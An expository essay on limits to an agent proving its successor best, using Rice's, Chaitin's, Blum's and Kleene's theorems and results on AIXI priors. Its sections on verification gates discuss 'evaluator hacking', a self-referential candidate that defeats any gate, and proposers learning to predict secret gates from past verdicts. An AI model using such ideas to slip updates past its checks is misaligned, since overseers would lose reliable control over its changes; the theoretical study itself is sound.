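# Can an agent prove that its successor is the best possible? Limits from Rice's theorem and Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

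## Agents, successors and proofs

A self-modifying agent is a program that can replace itself with another program. A bad replacement may be impossible to undo, so one obvious safeguard is to require a proof, before the change, that the new program is better or, more ambitiously, that no other program would be better. Two theorems limit what such proofs can establish. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no single procedure can test arbitrary programs for a property of what they compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a fixed set of true axioms can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their output. Both results build on work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s.

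The agent here is a deterministic program p. A candidate is a program that p evaluates as a possible replacement, and the successor is the candidate that p adopts. A score J measures how good each program is.

An agent has four tasks, numbered 0 to 3. A program completes a task if, given the task's number as input, it halts and outputs 1, and the program's score J is the number of tasks it completes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form with any number of tasks. The agent's current program p outputs 1 on tasks 0 and 1 and outputs 0 on the other two, so J(p) = 2. The candidate q outputs 1 on task 0. On each of the other tasks, it searches the odd numbers from 3 upward for one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors (as the even number 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does), and it outputs 1 if it finds one. If such an odd number exists, J(q) = 4 and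 q is an improvement. If none exists, q searches forever on three tasks, so J(q) = 1 and the agent loses a task by adopting it.

The code of q is a few lines long and can be read in full, but running it can show that it produces output and cannot show that it never will. A billion steps without output show only that the search takes more than a billion steps.

### Programs as numbers

For an agent to examine a candidate, one program has to take another as its input. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) showed how to do this by encoding programs as numbers. Turing's machines read and write symbols on a tape, following a table of instructions. Each instruction gives the machine's current state, the symbol under the reading head, the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state. Turing wrote the table in seven characters, then replaced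 each character with a digit from 1 to 7. One of his example machines prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Its first instruction (in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2) is written as DADDCRDAA, which becomes 313325311. The whole machine has four instructions and becomes the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

Anyone can recover the machine from the number. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads such a description and does what the described machine would do. The same encoding works for any agent that exists as a finite file. Moser and colleagues apply it to a trained model together with the code that runs it.

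Turing's paper also gives the relevant sense of "deterministic". In an "automatic machine", the current state and the scanned symbol completely determine the next move. Turing set aside "choice machines", which stop until an outside operator picks how to go on. In a deterministic agent, the code and the inputs determine every later step, including which candidate becomes the successor and what that successor does with its own inputs. Whether the successor scores higher than p therefore has a definite answer before anything is run. This does not mean that anyone can work out the answer in advance. The same is true of J(q), which q's code completely determines.

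### The halting problem

The search in q tests a new number each time, so a tool that looks for repeating loops would not catch it. Solving the halting problem would require a more general method, one that determines for any program and any input whether the program eventually halts.

No program can correctly report, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual modern argument. Suppose that a program H always halts and does this correctly. We can then use H to build a program d, which takes the code of a program a as its input and runs H to find out whether a halts when given its own code. If H reports that a halts, d loops forever. If H reports that a does not halt, d halts. When d is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports, so H is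 wrong about d and cannot exist.

A problem is decidable if one program halts with the right answer in every case, and the argument shows that the halting problem is undecidable. A machine can still list every pair of program and input that halts, by running every program on every input, a few steps of each in turn, and printing each pair when its program halts. Every halting pair eventually appears on the list, so the set of halting pairs is computably enumerable. No machine can list exactly the pairs that never halt. If one could, a program could decide the halting problem by checking both lists until the given pair appeared on one of them.

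### Theories and incompleteness

A theory T is a fixed set of axioms, the assumptions that proofs start from, and rules of inference. A machine must be able to check whether each line of a purported proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by these rules. Examples are Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and the set theory ZFC, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics.

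A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. This difference matters for an agent that acts on proofs, because a consistent but unsound theory could prove that q's search ends even though it never does.

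By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, every consistent theory containing a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel's method is constructive, so given the axioms, one can mechanically write down a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes.

The halting problem gives a short proof of a closely related version. Suppose that T is sound and that, for every program and input, it proves either that the program halts or that it does not. A machine could then decide the halting problem by searching the proofs in T until it found a proof of one of the two statements. No machine can decide the halting problem, so T must leave some cases open. In every open case the program runs forever, because a program that halts has a finite record of its run, and basic arithmetic is enough to verify that record.

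In the example, if the odd number exists, T can prove that q is better than p. If it does not exist, q is worse, and T may or may not be able to prove that. The theorem guarantees that there are endless searches that T cannot prove endless, but it does not establish whether this search is one of them. If the agent is instead running q and considering p, and no such odd number exists, switching to p would raise its score from 1 to 2, but T may be unable to prove this.

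The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that Gödel's theorem concerns what a particular theory T can derive, and that the common summary, "some truths cannot be proved", is a misunderstanding. Any statement that T fails to prove is provable in some other theory, if only the one that adds it as an axiom. The enlarged theory is also incomplete, as long as it stays consistent and a machine can still recognise its axioms. The theorem does not apply to some weaker theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication and is both complete and decidable.

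### Deciding and proving

Logicians use the word "undecidable" in two ways. A problem is undecidable if no single program gets every case right, and a statement is undecidable in a given theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Arguments about self-improvement can easily confuse the two, so it is safer to call the statements unprovable or independent and keep "undecidable" for problems.

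A problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many cases. A single yes-or-no question, such as whether q halts on task 1, is always decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A true statement can be unprovable only relative to a fixed theory, since every true statement is an axiom of some sound theory.

An agent that evaluates successors can run into either limit. It might want one method that determines, for every pair of programs, whether the candidate is better. Rice's theorem rules this out for scores like the one above, but it does not show that a particular upgrade cannot be proved better. For example, a program that outputs 1 immediately on every input completes all four tasks, and a proof that it beats p takes two lines. The agent might instead want to prove one specific claim from its own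 axioms, such as that no shorter program has the same output as the one it has chosen. By Chaitin's theorem, a sound theory cannot prove any claim of this kind for programs past a certain length.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Chaitin's theorem is about the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts.

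A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop and a counter. The loop takes a fixed number of bits, and the number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits in binary. Two million zeros need only one more bit for the counter.

A million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, almost always have high complexity. A program can quote the string in full, which takes slightly more than a million bits, and usually no much shorter program outputs it. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^20, or about one in a million, can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Chaitin (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, recalls working out results of this kind in 1965, when he defined a random string as one with near-maximal complexity.

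Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. Legg explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that this is because a universal machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. The constant can be much larger than the complexity of a short string, but it matters little for a very long one.

No program computes K(x) for every x, but *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes how a machine can approach it from above. The machine runs all programs shorter than x for t steps, notes the shortest one that has output x so far, and repeats with a larger t. The estimate eventually falls to K(x), but in general nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt with x as its output. A 500-bit program that outputs x is enough to prove that K(x) is at most 500, but proving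 that K(x) is at least 500 requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that seem to run forever. Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output, so proving that a program is elegant always means proving a lower bound of this kind.

### Chronology

- 1931: Gödel proved that one comprehensive theory, a variant of the system in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, is incomplete. The fully general theorem had to wait for an exact definition of computation, which Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing supplied between 1934 and 1936.
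- 1936: Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will go on printing digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Textbooks often credit him with the halting problem as well, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in his paper. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952 and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still consider a qualified credit to Turing reasonable, since the symbol-printing problem is equivalent to the halting problem.
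- 1953: Rice extended undecidability from halting to every nontrivial property of what programs compute.
- 1970 to 1974: Chaitin published his first incompleteness result based on program size in a research report in Rio de Janeiro. The fuller version of 1974 measures a theory by the size in bits of the program that generates its theorems.
- 2003: Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes his own caveat that such a machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove.
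- 2006: Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

Several formal papers followed in 2026. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* proves that a system that revises itself any number of times can decide only what a single fixed program could decide with the same outside help. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* constructs the short program central to Chaitin's proof inside a formal theory without quantifiers. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* combines Gödel's and Rice's theorems with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which concerns finite structures. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats Rice's theorem as one of two formal obstacles to recursive self-improvement.

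Moser and colleagues published a model of an agent whose updates must pass an automatic accept-or-reject check. They also published a version of their three main theorems in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. They claim no new technique in computability theory, and they describe their result on checking a single candidate as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

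## Stating what "best successor" means

An agent that calls q its best successor could be making any of four claims:

- q beats p: J(q) > J(p).
- q is the best of a finite list q1, …, qn that contains it: J(q) ≥ J(qi) for every i from 1 to n.
- q is at least as good as every program: J(q) ≥ J(r) for every program r.
- Adopting q now is worth more than searching further: u(adopt q at time t) > u(keep searching at time t), where u is the reward that the agent can expect over the rest of its life.

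### What each claim has to rule out

To prove that q beats p, an agent needs a lower bound on J(q) and an upper bound on J(p). Running q can give the lower bound, since the agent sees an output for each task q completes. Running p gives the upper bound only if p halts with a wrong answer on enough tasks. If p fails a task by running forever, the agent has to prove that p will never complete it.

Proving that one member of a list is the best requires an upper bound on the score of every other member. If we add to the earlier example a candidate s that outputs 1 on tasks 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 0 on task 3, then J(s) = 3. Four short runs each of s and p are enough to prove that s beats p. But s is the best of p, q and s only if the odd number that q searches for does not exist, so proving that s is the best of these three programs would settle one of the oldest open problems in mathematics.

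There are infinitely many programs to compare, so the proof needs a general argument that also covers programs nobody has written. The claim is false for s, because a program that outputs 1 on every input scores 4. Even a program that is at least as good as every other may not beat p, because p may have the same score.

The claim about adopting q now compares two actions, adopting q and continuing to search. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, calls his machine's rewrites "globally optimal" in this sense. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and earns one point per step for every task its program completes, which gives 2 points with p, 3 with s and 4 with the program that always outputs 1. The agent has found s, and its search would need another 600 steps to find the 4-point program. Adopting s now and keeping it earns 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 points. Keeping p until the search succeeds and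 then switching earns 2 × 600 + 4 × 400 = 2,800 points. Adopting s is therefore worth more than searching, although s is not the best program. If the search needed only 400 more steps, searching would earn 3,200 points and the claim would be false. To prove the claim, the agent has to rule out that its search would find the better program within 500 steps. As Schmidhuber points out, it needs only a proof of which option is worth more, not the exact value of either.

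### Score, candidates, resources and environment

None of these claims has a definite meaning until someone fixes the score, the class of candidates, the resource limits and the environment.

Two reasonable scores can rank the same programs in opposite orders. A program that earns 10 points or nothing with equal probability has a higher expected reward than one that always earns 4, but a lower worst-case reward. Schmidhuber's main example of a utility function is the expected sum of future rewards, and he also allows worst-case performance or reward per unit of time.

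The class of candidates may be a list of files, all programs up to some length, all programs that come with a proof of correctness, or all programs without restriction. Adding candidates to the class can only make the claim harder to satisfy. In the example, s is the best candidate when the class contains only p and s, but not when it contains all programs.

Resource limits can reverse a ranking too. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score J_T, which counts a task only if the program completes it within T steps. A program that idles for a million steps and then outputs 1 on every task has J = 4, but at T = 1,000 its bounded score is 0 and p ranks above it. A limit can also make an open question easy to answer. If q searches for a billion steps on tasks 1, 2 and 3 without output, its bounded score at T = 1,000,000,000 is 1. Then s has the highest bounded score of the three programs, whatever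 q would have found later.

If the score comes from interaction with an environment, the claim also depends on what the agent may assume about that environment. Schmidhuber writes these assumptions into the agent's axioms. They can describe a completely predictable environment, or specify only that the environment follows some unknown probability distribution from a given set. Moser and colleagues warn that limiting the number of interactions is not enough to make expected reward computable. They also require finitely many actions and observations, computable rational probabilities and rewards, and a cap on the agent's computation at each step.

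### Optima that are easy to prove

The simplest score in Moser and colleagues' paper gives a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The program "print 1" is provably unbeatable on this score because it scores 1, and no program can score higher. The proof covers infinitely many other programs without examining any of them. The same argument works whenever the score has a maximum by definition and some candidate can be proved to reach it.

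An agent can therefore sometimes prove that its successor is optimal, so a correct statement of the limits has to say what fails and for which programs. For example, Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is right about every pair of programs, using the same score on which "print 1" is optimal. This is compatible with an agent proving its successor optimal because the agent can choose a successor whose score is obvious, while a gate has to judge whatever program it receives.

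A proof that the agent should stop searching can also be short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly, but the agent's current program starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. With simple axioms about this environment, it takes only a few lines to prove that the agent should stop the set-up and press the lever.

With other scores, the best candidates are hard to recognise. For example, if the score rewards short programs with a given output, the best candidates are the elegant programs.

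### Optima that do not exist

Suppose that a program's score is the number it outputs on input 0, or 0 if it outputs none. A program that outputs n scores lower than one that outputs n + 1, so no program is best, and an agent can prove this in one line. A ceiling on the score does not guarantee a best program. If a program that outputs n scores 1 − 1/(n + 1), an output of 9 scores 0.9, but larger outputs still score higher and none reaches 1. A limit on program length does guarantee a best program. There are only finitely many programs of up to 1,000 bits, so at least one of them has the highest score, though this gives no method for finding it.

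### Blum's speed-up theorem

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there may be no best program even when every candidate computes the same function and only speed counts. Take any computable function r, however fast it grows. Then there is a computable function f such that for every program i that computes f, another program j also computes f and satisfies

r(running time of j on n) ≤ running time of i on n

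for all but finitely many inputs n. If r(m) = 2^m and program i takes 2^65,536 steps on some large input, program j takes at most 65,536. The theorem then applies to j, so a third program is exponentially faster again, and so on without end. On any single input the improvement must stop, since a running time is a positive whole number. The later speed-ups therefore begin at larger and larger inputs.

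Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), give a proof that measures the tape a Turing machine uses instead of its running time. They number the machines 1, 2, 3, … and define h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1. For r(m) = 2^m, the first values of h are 1, 3, 9, 513 and 2^513 + 1.

The construction goes through the inputs in order. At input n, it looks for the lowest-numbered machine i below n that it has not yet crossed off and that uses fewer than h(n − i) tape cells on n. If it finds one, it sets f(n) to that machine's output plus 1 and crosses the machine off. Otherwise it sets f(n) = 0. Each crossed-off machine's output therefore differs from f on at least one input. If machine i used fewer than h(n − i) cells on infinitely many inputs n, the construction would eventually cross it off. So any machine i that computes f uses at least h(n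 − i) cells on all but finitely many inputs.

For every k, however, some program computes f within h(n − k) cells. The construction crosses off only some of the first k machines, and it has crossed off the last of these by some input v. The program stores the values of f up to v in a table. Beyond v, it needs to simulate only the machines after the first k, which have smaller tape allowances. With k = i + 1, the program uses at most h(n − i − 1) cells on large inputs, while machine i uses at least h(n − i), which is more than r(h(n − i − 1)).

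The proof shows that v exists but gives no way to compute it, because nobody can tell in general whether a machine that has survived so far will be crossed off later. In *Ten Years of Speedup*, van Emde Boas (1975) reports a later theorem of Blum's that for a sufficiently large speed-up no program can turn every program for f into a faster one. He adds that the faster program belongs to a known finite set of programs, all about equally fast, but the others may give a few wrong answers. An agent that has to compute f can thus know that this set contains a far better successor without knowing which program it is.

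Faster hardware does not remove the effect. Hartmanis and Hopcroft imagine one computer that performs one operation every hundred years and another that is enormously faster. If a function has a large enough speed-up, then for every program on the fast computer, some program on the slow one finishes sooner on large inputs.

Blum's theorem may not matter in practice. Van Emde Boas says that a program that becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10^1000 is useless. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) notes that Blum's function is an artificial construction, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that many functions have nearly best programs. Blum's theorem refutes the assumption that a fastest program always exists, but it does not show that a particular useful function lacks one.

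Restricting the class of candidates can restore an optimum. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that divides its time between searching for proofs and running programs it has proved correct. It is as fast as the fastest provably correct program for the problem, up to a factor of 5 and some lower-order terms. It avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs without a correctness proof.

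### Optimality relative to a prior

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for an unknown environment. AIXI starts with a prior that gives every computable environment a weight, with more weight for those that a shorter program can describe. It then takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined the intelligence of any policy (a rule for choosing actions) as its expected reward averaged over all these environments, using the same weights.

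AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by definition, but it is not computable. Programs can come as close to its score as one likes, but none reaches it, so this score has no maximum among programs either. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step before, a program that copies AIXI's first 44 steps from a table comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score, whatever it does afterwards.

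The prior also depends on the reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs describing the environments. Changing that machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the effect on AIXI has no comparable limit. Their "dogmatic prior" can make almost any behaviour optimal. For a chosen computable policy, it gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward after the first departure. An agent that follows the policy never observes what happens after a departure, so its experience never reduces that weight.

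In one version of the construction, the threatening environment keeps a weight of about 0.91, so an agent that departs from the policy can expect a reward of at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI gets a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

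Even a policy that does nothing can score within any chosen margin of the highest score, given a suitable reference machine. An agent that used such a machine could validly prove that its idle successor is nearly optimal. The machine need not be very strange. In the version with the weight of 0.91, the machine can run any program for the ordinary machine with only 4 extra bits, though translating in the other direction takes enough bits to describe the policy. One could require short translations in both directions, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the machine used for comparison.

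Pareto optimality compares policies without assigning weights to environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard when the class of environments contains all computable ones. Wherever another policy would act differently, some environment rewards the first policy's choice and punishes the other's, so the other policy does worse in that environment.

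More exploration can reduce the dependence on the prior. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore whose average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero for any choice of reference machine. They doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap where all options are poor and the best one is easy to find. BayesExp also takes exploratory actions that it expects will greatly reduce its reward.

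### Signs of an underspecified claim

An optimality claim needs more detail, or says very little, if any of the following applies:

- It does not say which candidates count, and one more candidate could make it false.
- The evidence comes from tests with a time limit, but the claim is about what programs do without one.
- It gives no reason why a best candidate exists. "The fastest program for f" may refer to nothing.
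- It holds "up to a constant" or "for almost all inputs", without a size for the constant or a point where the exceptions end.
- A different reference machine or prior, with no weaker justification, would change the winner.
- Every candidate satisfies it.
- It calls a successor "globally optimal" without saying whether this means the best of all programs or a better choice than further search.

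## Why no general test for improvement exists

An agent p with many candidate successors could use a gate, a procedure that takes p and a candidate q, always halts, and accepts or rejects q. A gate that is sound (it accepts only improvements) and complete (it accepts every improvement) would decide whether J(q) > J(p) for every pair of programs. Rice's theorem rules out such a gate for almost every score J that depends only on what programs compute.

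### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on which inputs a program halts on and what it outputs for them. "Outputs 1 on task 0" is extensional. "Contains a loop" and "halts within 1,000 steps" are not, because programs can compute the same function with different code or at different speeds. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do.

Rice's theorem states that no program decides a nontrivial extensional property. To prove it, suppose that a program D decides one. Let n be a program that runs forever on every input. We can assume that n lacks the property, since otherwise we can use the opposite property and swap D's answers. The property is nontrivial, so some program g has it. To find out whether a program a halts on an input x, we write a program c that does two things on any input y:

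1. Run a on x and ignore the output.
2. Run g on y and return its output.

If a halts on x, then c reaches the second step and computes the same function as g, so c has the property. If a runs forever on x, then c never finishes the first step and computes the same function as n, so c lacks the property. We could therefore use D's answer about c to determine whether a halts on x. No program can do this for every a and x, so D cannot exist.

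For example, let a be the earlier example's search for an odd number, and let g output 1 on every input. Then c outputs 1 on task 0 if the number exists and runs forever if it does not. A general test for "outputs 1 on task 0" would have to settle whether the number exists, along with every other question we can phrase as a search.

### Comparing candidates with one agent

In the example with four tasks, the agent p has J(p) = 2, so a candidate is better than p if it completes at least three tasks. This property depends only on the candidate. It is extensional because J counts completed tasks without a time limit, and it is nontrivial because a program that always outputs 1 beats p and a program that never halts does not. By Rice's theorem, no gate is right about every candidate for this p.

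If g outputs 1 on every input, the program c from the proof scores 4 when a halts on x and 0 when it does not. The gate would therefore have to solve the halting problem even if it compared candidates only with g, whose score is known.

Moser and colleagues show that the argument needs only two conditions:

- The score is extensional.
- Two programs have scores that can be compared, and one score is higher than the other.

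If every program had the same score, a gate that rejects everything would be sound and complete. The same can be true when scores differ, because some scores have several parts. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Suppose that q improves on p only if it is at least as good at both games and better at one. If every program were good at exactly one of the two games, no program would improve on any other, and rejecting everything would again be correct.

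Some program must also score higher than the agent p. If p already has the highest possible score, a gate for p alone can reject every program.

Most scores of interest meet these conditions. Moser and colleagues mention the success rate on a set of benchmark tasks and the expected reward over a fixed number of interactions with a random environment. Both are extensional if the program has unlimited time to compute each answer.

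Speed is not extensional, so Rice's theorem does not directly cover a score that rewards it. But an agent that replaces its code with a faster version usually wants the new code to compute the same function as the old. Computing the same function as the old code is an extensional and nontrivial property, so no general test for it exists either.

Limiting the test to successors that a self-modifying agent can reach does not always make the problem easier. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe a self-modifying program that can reach any source code through a finite series of rewrites, so the limit excludes nothing. They also apply Rice's theorem to a fixed performance threshold instead of a comparison with p, with the same result.

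### Programs that use their own code

Moser and colleagues also prove the result by constructing a candidate that the gate gets wrong. The candidate runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. It needs access to its code to do this, but it cannot simply contain a full copy, because that would leave no room for anything else.

Programs that print their own code, known as quines, avoid this problem. Here is one in Python, a slightly shortened version of an example by Zhang and colleagues:

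`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template for the program, with `%r` marking where the quoted text belongs. The last instruction replaces `%r` with the template itself, including the quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the whole program.

Kleene's recursion theorem extends this from printing to any use of a program's own code. Let f be a computable function that maps programs to programs. Then there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function. For example, if f maps each program p to a program that prints the code of p, then e prints its own code.

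To prove this, for any program x, let d(x) be the program that runs x on x's own code, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on d(x)'s own input. We can write down d(x) without running x, so d is computable. Let v be a program that computes f(d(x)) from x, and let e = d(v). By the definition of d, e first runs v on v's own code, which outputs f(d(v)), or f(e). Then e runs f(e) on its input, so e and f(e) compute the same function.

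### A candidate that defeats the gate

Moser and colleagues use their simplest score, J, which is 1 for programs that output 1 on input 0 and 0 for all others. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0, and let V be any gate. For every program e, let f(e) be the program that runs V on the pair (p, e), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. Kleene's theorem gives a program q that computes the same function as f(q). So on input 0, q outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects it.

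V always halts, so it must either accept or reject q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0, so q is no better than p and V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1, so q is better than p and V is not complete.

Each gate has its own q:

| Gate | Verdict on its q | Output of q | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Accept | 0 | Accepts a candidate no better than p |
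| Reject everything | Reject | 1 | Rejects an improvement |
| Run the candidate for a million steps and accept if it outputs 1 | Reject | 1 | Rejects an improvement |

In the last row, q has to run the gate before it can output anything, and the gate takes at least as many steps as it simulates, so q cannot finish within the million steps. The gate runs out of time and rejects q, and q then outputs 1. Removing the time limit does not help, because the gate would run q, q would run the gate, and neither would ever halt, whereas a gate must always halt.

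Moser and colleagues present q as the formal counterpart of "evaluator hacking", where a system that proposes updates exploits the evaluator that checks them. Their construction adds less to Rice's theorem than they suggest. The theorem states only that no correct test exists, but its proof also leads to a specific candidate. If we build a halting tester from V, the self-referential program from the halting problem defeats the tester, and the corresponding candidate c defeats V. But c runs forever when V wrongly accepts it, whereas q always halts, so V can fail even on a candidate that never gets stuck in a loop.

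### Finding one improvement

An agent may only need to find one improvement in a list of proposals, rather than judge every candidate. Rice's theorem does not directly apply to this task, but Moser and colleagues prove that the task is also impossible in general.

In their model, a program called an enumerator lists proposals for p. A searcher receives p and the enumerator's code. It must always halt and either return one of the proposals or report that it found no improvement. The searcher is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

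No searcher is both for every enumerator. Given a searcher S, Kleene's theorem supplies an enumerator that proposes a program q first and p itself in every later position. On input 0, q runs S on p and this enumerator, then outputs 0 if S returns q and 1 otherwise. As before, J(p) = 0. S can do three things:

- It returns q. Then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so S is not sound.
- It returns p. No program is better than itself, so S is not sound.
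- It reports that it found no improvement. Then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so S is not weakly complete.

The list contains only two different programs, so a short list of candidates is not enough to make the problem solvable. The proof also depends on S always halting. If an agent knows that J(p) = 0, it can run all the proposals side by side and adopt the first one that outputs 1. This finds an improvement whenever the list contains one, but it never stops if the list contains none. With the enumerator above, q would run the search, the search would run q, and neither would ever produce an output.

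### Gates that flip coins

A candidate cannot predict the output of a gate that makes random choices. Moser and colleagues therefore consider gates that flip fair coins and may be wrong. For every pair of programs, such a gate must accept an improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. They prove that no gate that halts on every sequence of coin flips can do this.

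Letting the gate flip coins does not help, because an ordinary program can try every sequence of flips. The sequences form a tree that branches in two at each flip, and every path ends because the gate always halts. Such a tree is finite (König's lemma), so the program can follow every path and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. The program accepts if that probability is at least 1/2. For example, if a gate flips two coins and accepts on three of the four results, the probability is 3/4 and the program accepts. If the coin-flipping gate met the error bounds, this program would be a sound and complete gate without any randomness, and no such gate exists.

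The same argument works for any error probability below 1/2. It fails at exactly 1/2, because a gate that ignores the candidate and decides by a single coin flip has that error probability on every pair. Moser and colleagues also use a 1956 theorem to extend the result to gates that halt with probability 1 but could in principle keep flipping coins forever.

### Hidden gates and gates with memory

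Constructing q requires the gate's code. Keeping the code secret therefore stops whoever proposes the candidates from constructing q, but q still exists and the gate is still wrong about it. Moser and colleagues add that this protection weakens with use, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.

A gate that is wrong about some programs may still be worth having. If the process that produces candidates has no information about the gate, it may never produce one that the gate gets wrong. Any argument for this would have to rely on facts about that process, since no gate is right about all programs.

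A gate with memory can change its behaviour from one check to the next. But in any given state, it is an ordinary gate with a fixed response to each candidate, so there is a candidate q it gets wrong in that state. Suppose the gate keeps a list of its past mistakes and rejects any candidate on it. Each addition to the list creates a slightly different gate, which has its own q.

Dividing the work among several programs makes no difference either, because a single program can simulate a proposer, a reviewer and the messages between them. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a human, because they do not model a human as a computable procedure that always halts. The theorem therefore does not apply to such a gate, but the gate's verdicts can still be wrong.

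### Correct on every input

The scores so far involve a finite number of tasks. An agent might also want to know whether a candidate gives the right answer on every possible input. This is harder than the halting problem, in a sense that the arithmetical hierarchy makes exact. As nLab's *arithmetical hierarchy* explains, the hierarchy classifies sets of whole numbers by the complexity of the formulas that define them. Three of its levels matter here:

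- Σ₁ statements have the form "there is a t such that…", followed by something that a program can check. "q halts on task 0" is one: there is a number of steps t after which q has halted.
- Π₁ statements have the form "for every t…". "q never halts on task 0" is one.
- Π₂ statements have the form "for every x there is a t such that…". "q outputs 1 on every input" is one: for every input x there is a number of steps t within which q outputs 1 on x.

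We can see that the last problem is harder by considering a procedure that keeps running and may revise its verdict. It succeeds if it changes its verdict only finitely many times and the final verdict is right, even if nobody can tell when the last change has happened. Such a procedure succeeds on the halting problem by starting with the verdict "does not halt", running the program, and changing the verdict if the program halts.

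The procedure can also handle improvement on the four tasks by running p and q on all of them in parallel and reporting whether q has completed more than p so far. Each program can complete at most four tasks, so the verdict changes at most eight times.

No revising procedure can determine, for every program, whether it outputs 1 on every input. Suppose a procedure R could, printing its current verdict at every step and eventually settling on the correct one. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program e that, on input x, runs R on e's own code, skips the first x verdicts, and outputs 1 once R prints another "no". If R settles on "yes", it prints "no" only finitely many times, so e never outputs anything when x is large enough, and "yes" is wrong. If R settles on "no", it prints another "no" after the first x verdicts, whatever x is, so e outputs 1 on every input, and "no" is wrong.

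Even a device that correctly answered every question about halting would not be enough for a general test. With it, we could settle whether q beats p on the four tasks by asking at most eight questions about which runs halt and checking the outputs of those that do. But no program using the device could determine, for every program, whether it outputs 1 on every input. If one could, a revising procedure could do the same by assuming that each program the device was asked about never halts, and starting again with the corrected answer whenever one did halt. This would contradict the result about R.

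Tests cannot confirm that a program outputs 1 on every task, since one that does so on the first billion tasks may run forever on the next. Confirming that it outputs 1 on task 0 takes only one successful run. Both problems are undecidable in general, so that word alone does not distinguish them. *The Undervalued Kleene Hierarchy*, a forum post, argues that the hierarchy, which does distinguish them, should be a standard tool for reasoning about agents and verification.

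### What Rice's theorem does not rule out

Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as an obstacle to self-improvement by Levin search, a systematic search through all programs up to some length. He says that it is impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for a nontrivial property such as being very intelligent. The theorem implies that every such test gets at least one program wrong, but that program may differ from test to test, and the theorem does not require a test to fail on most programs.

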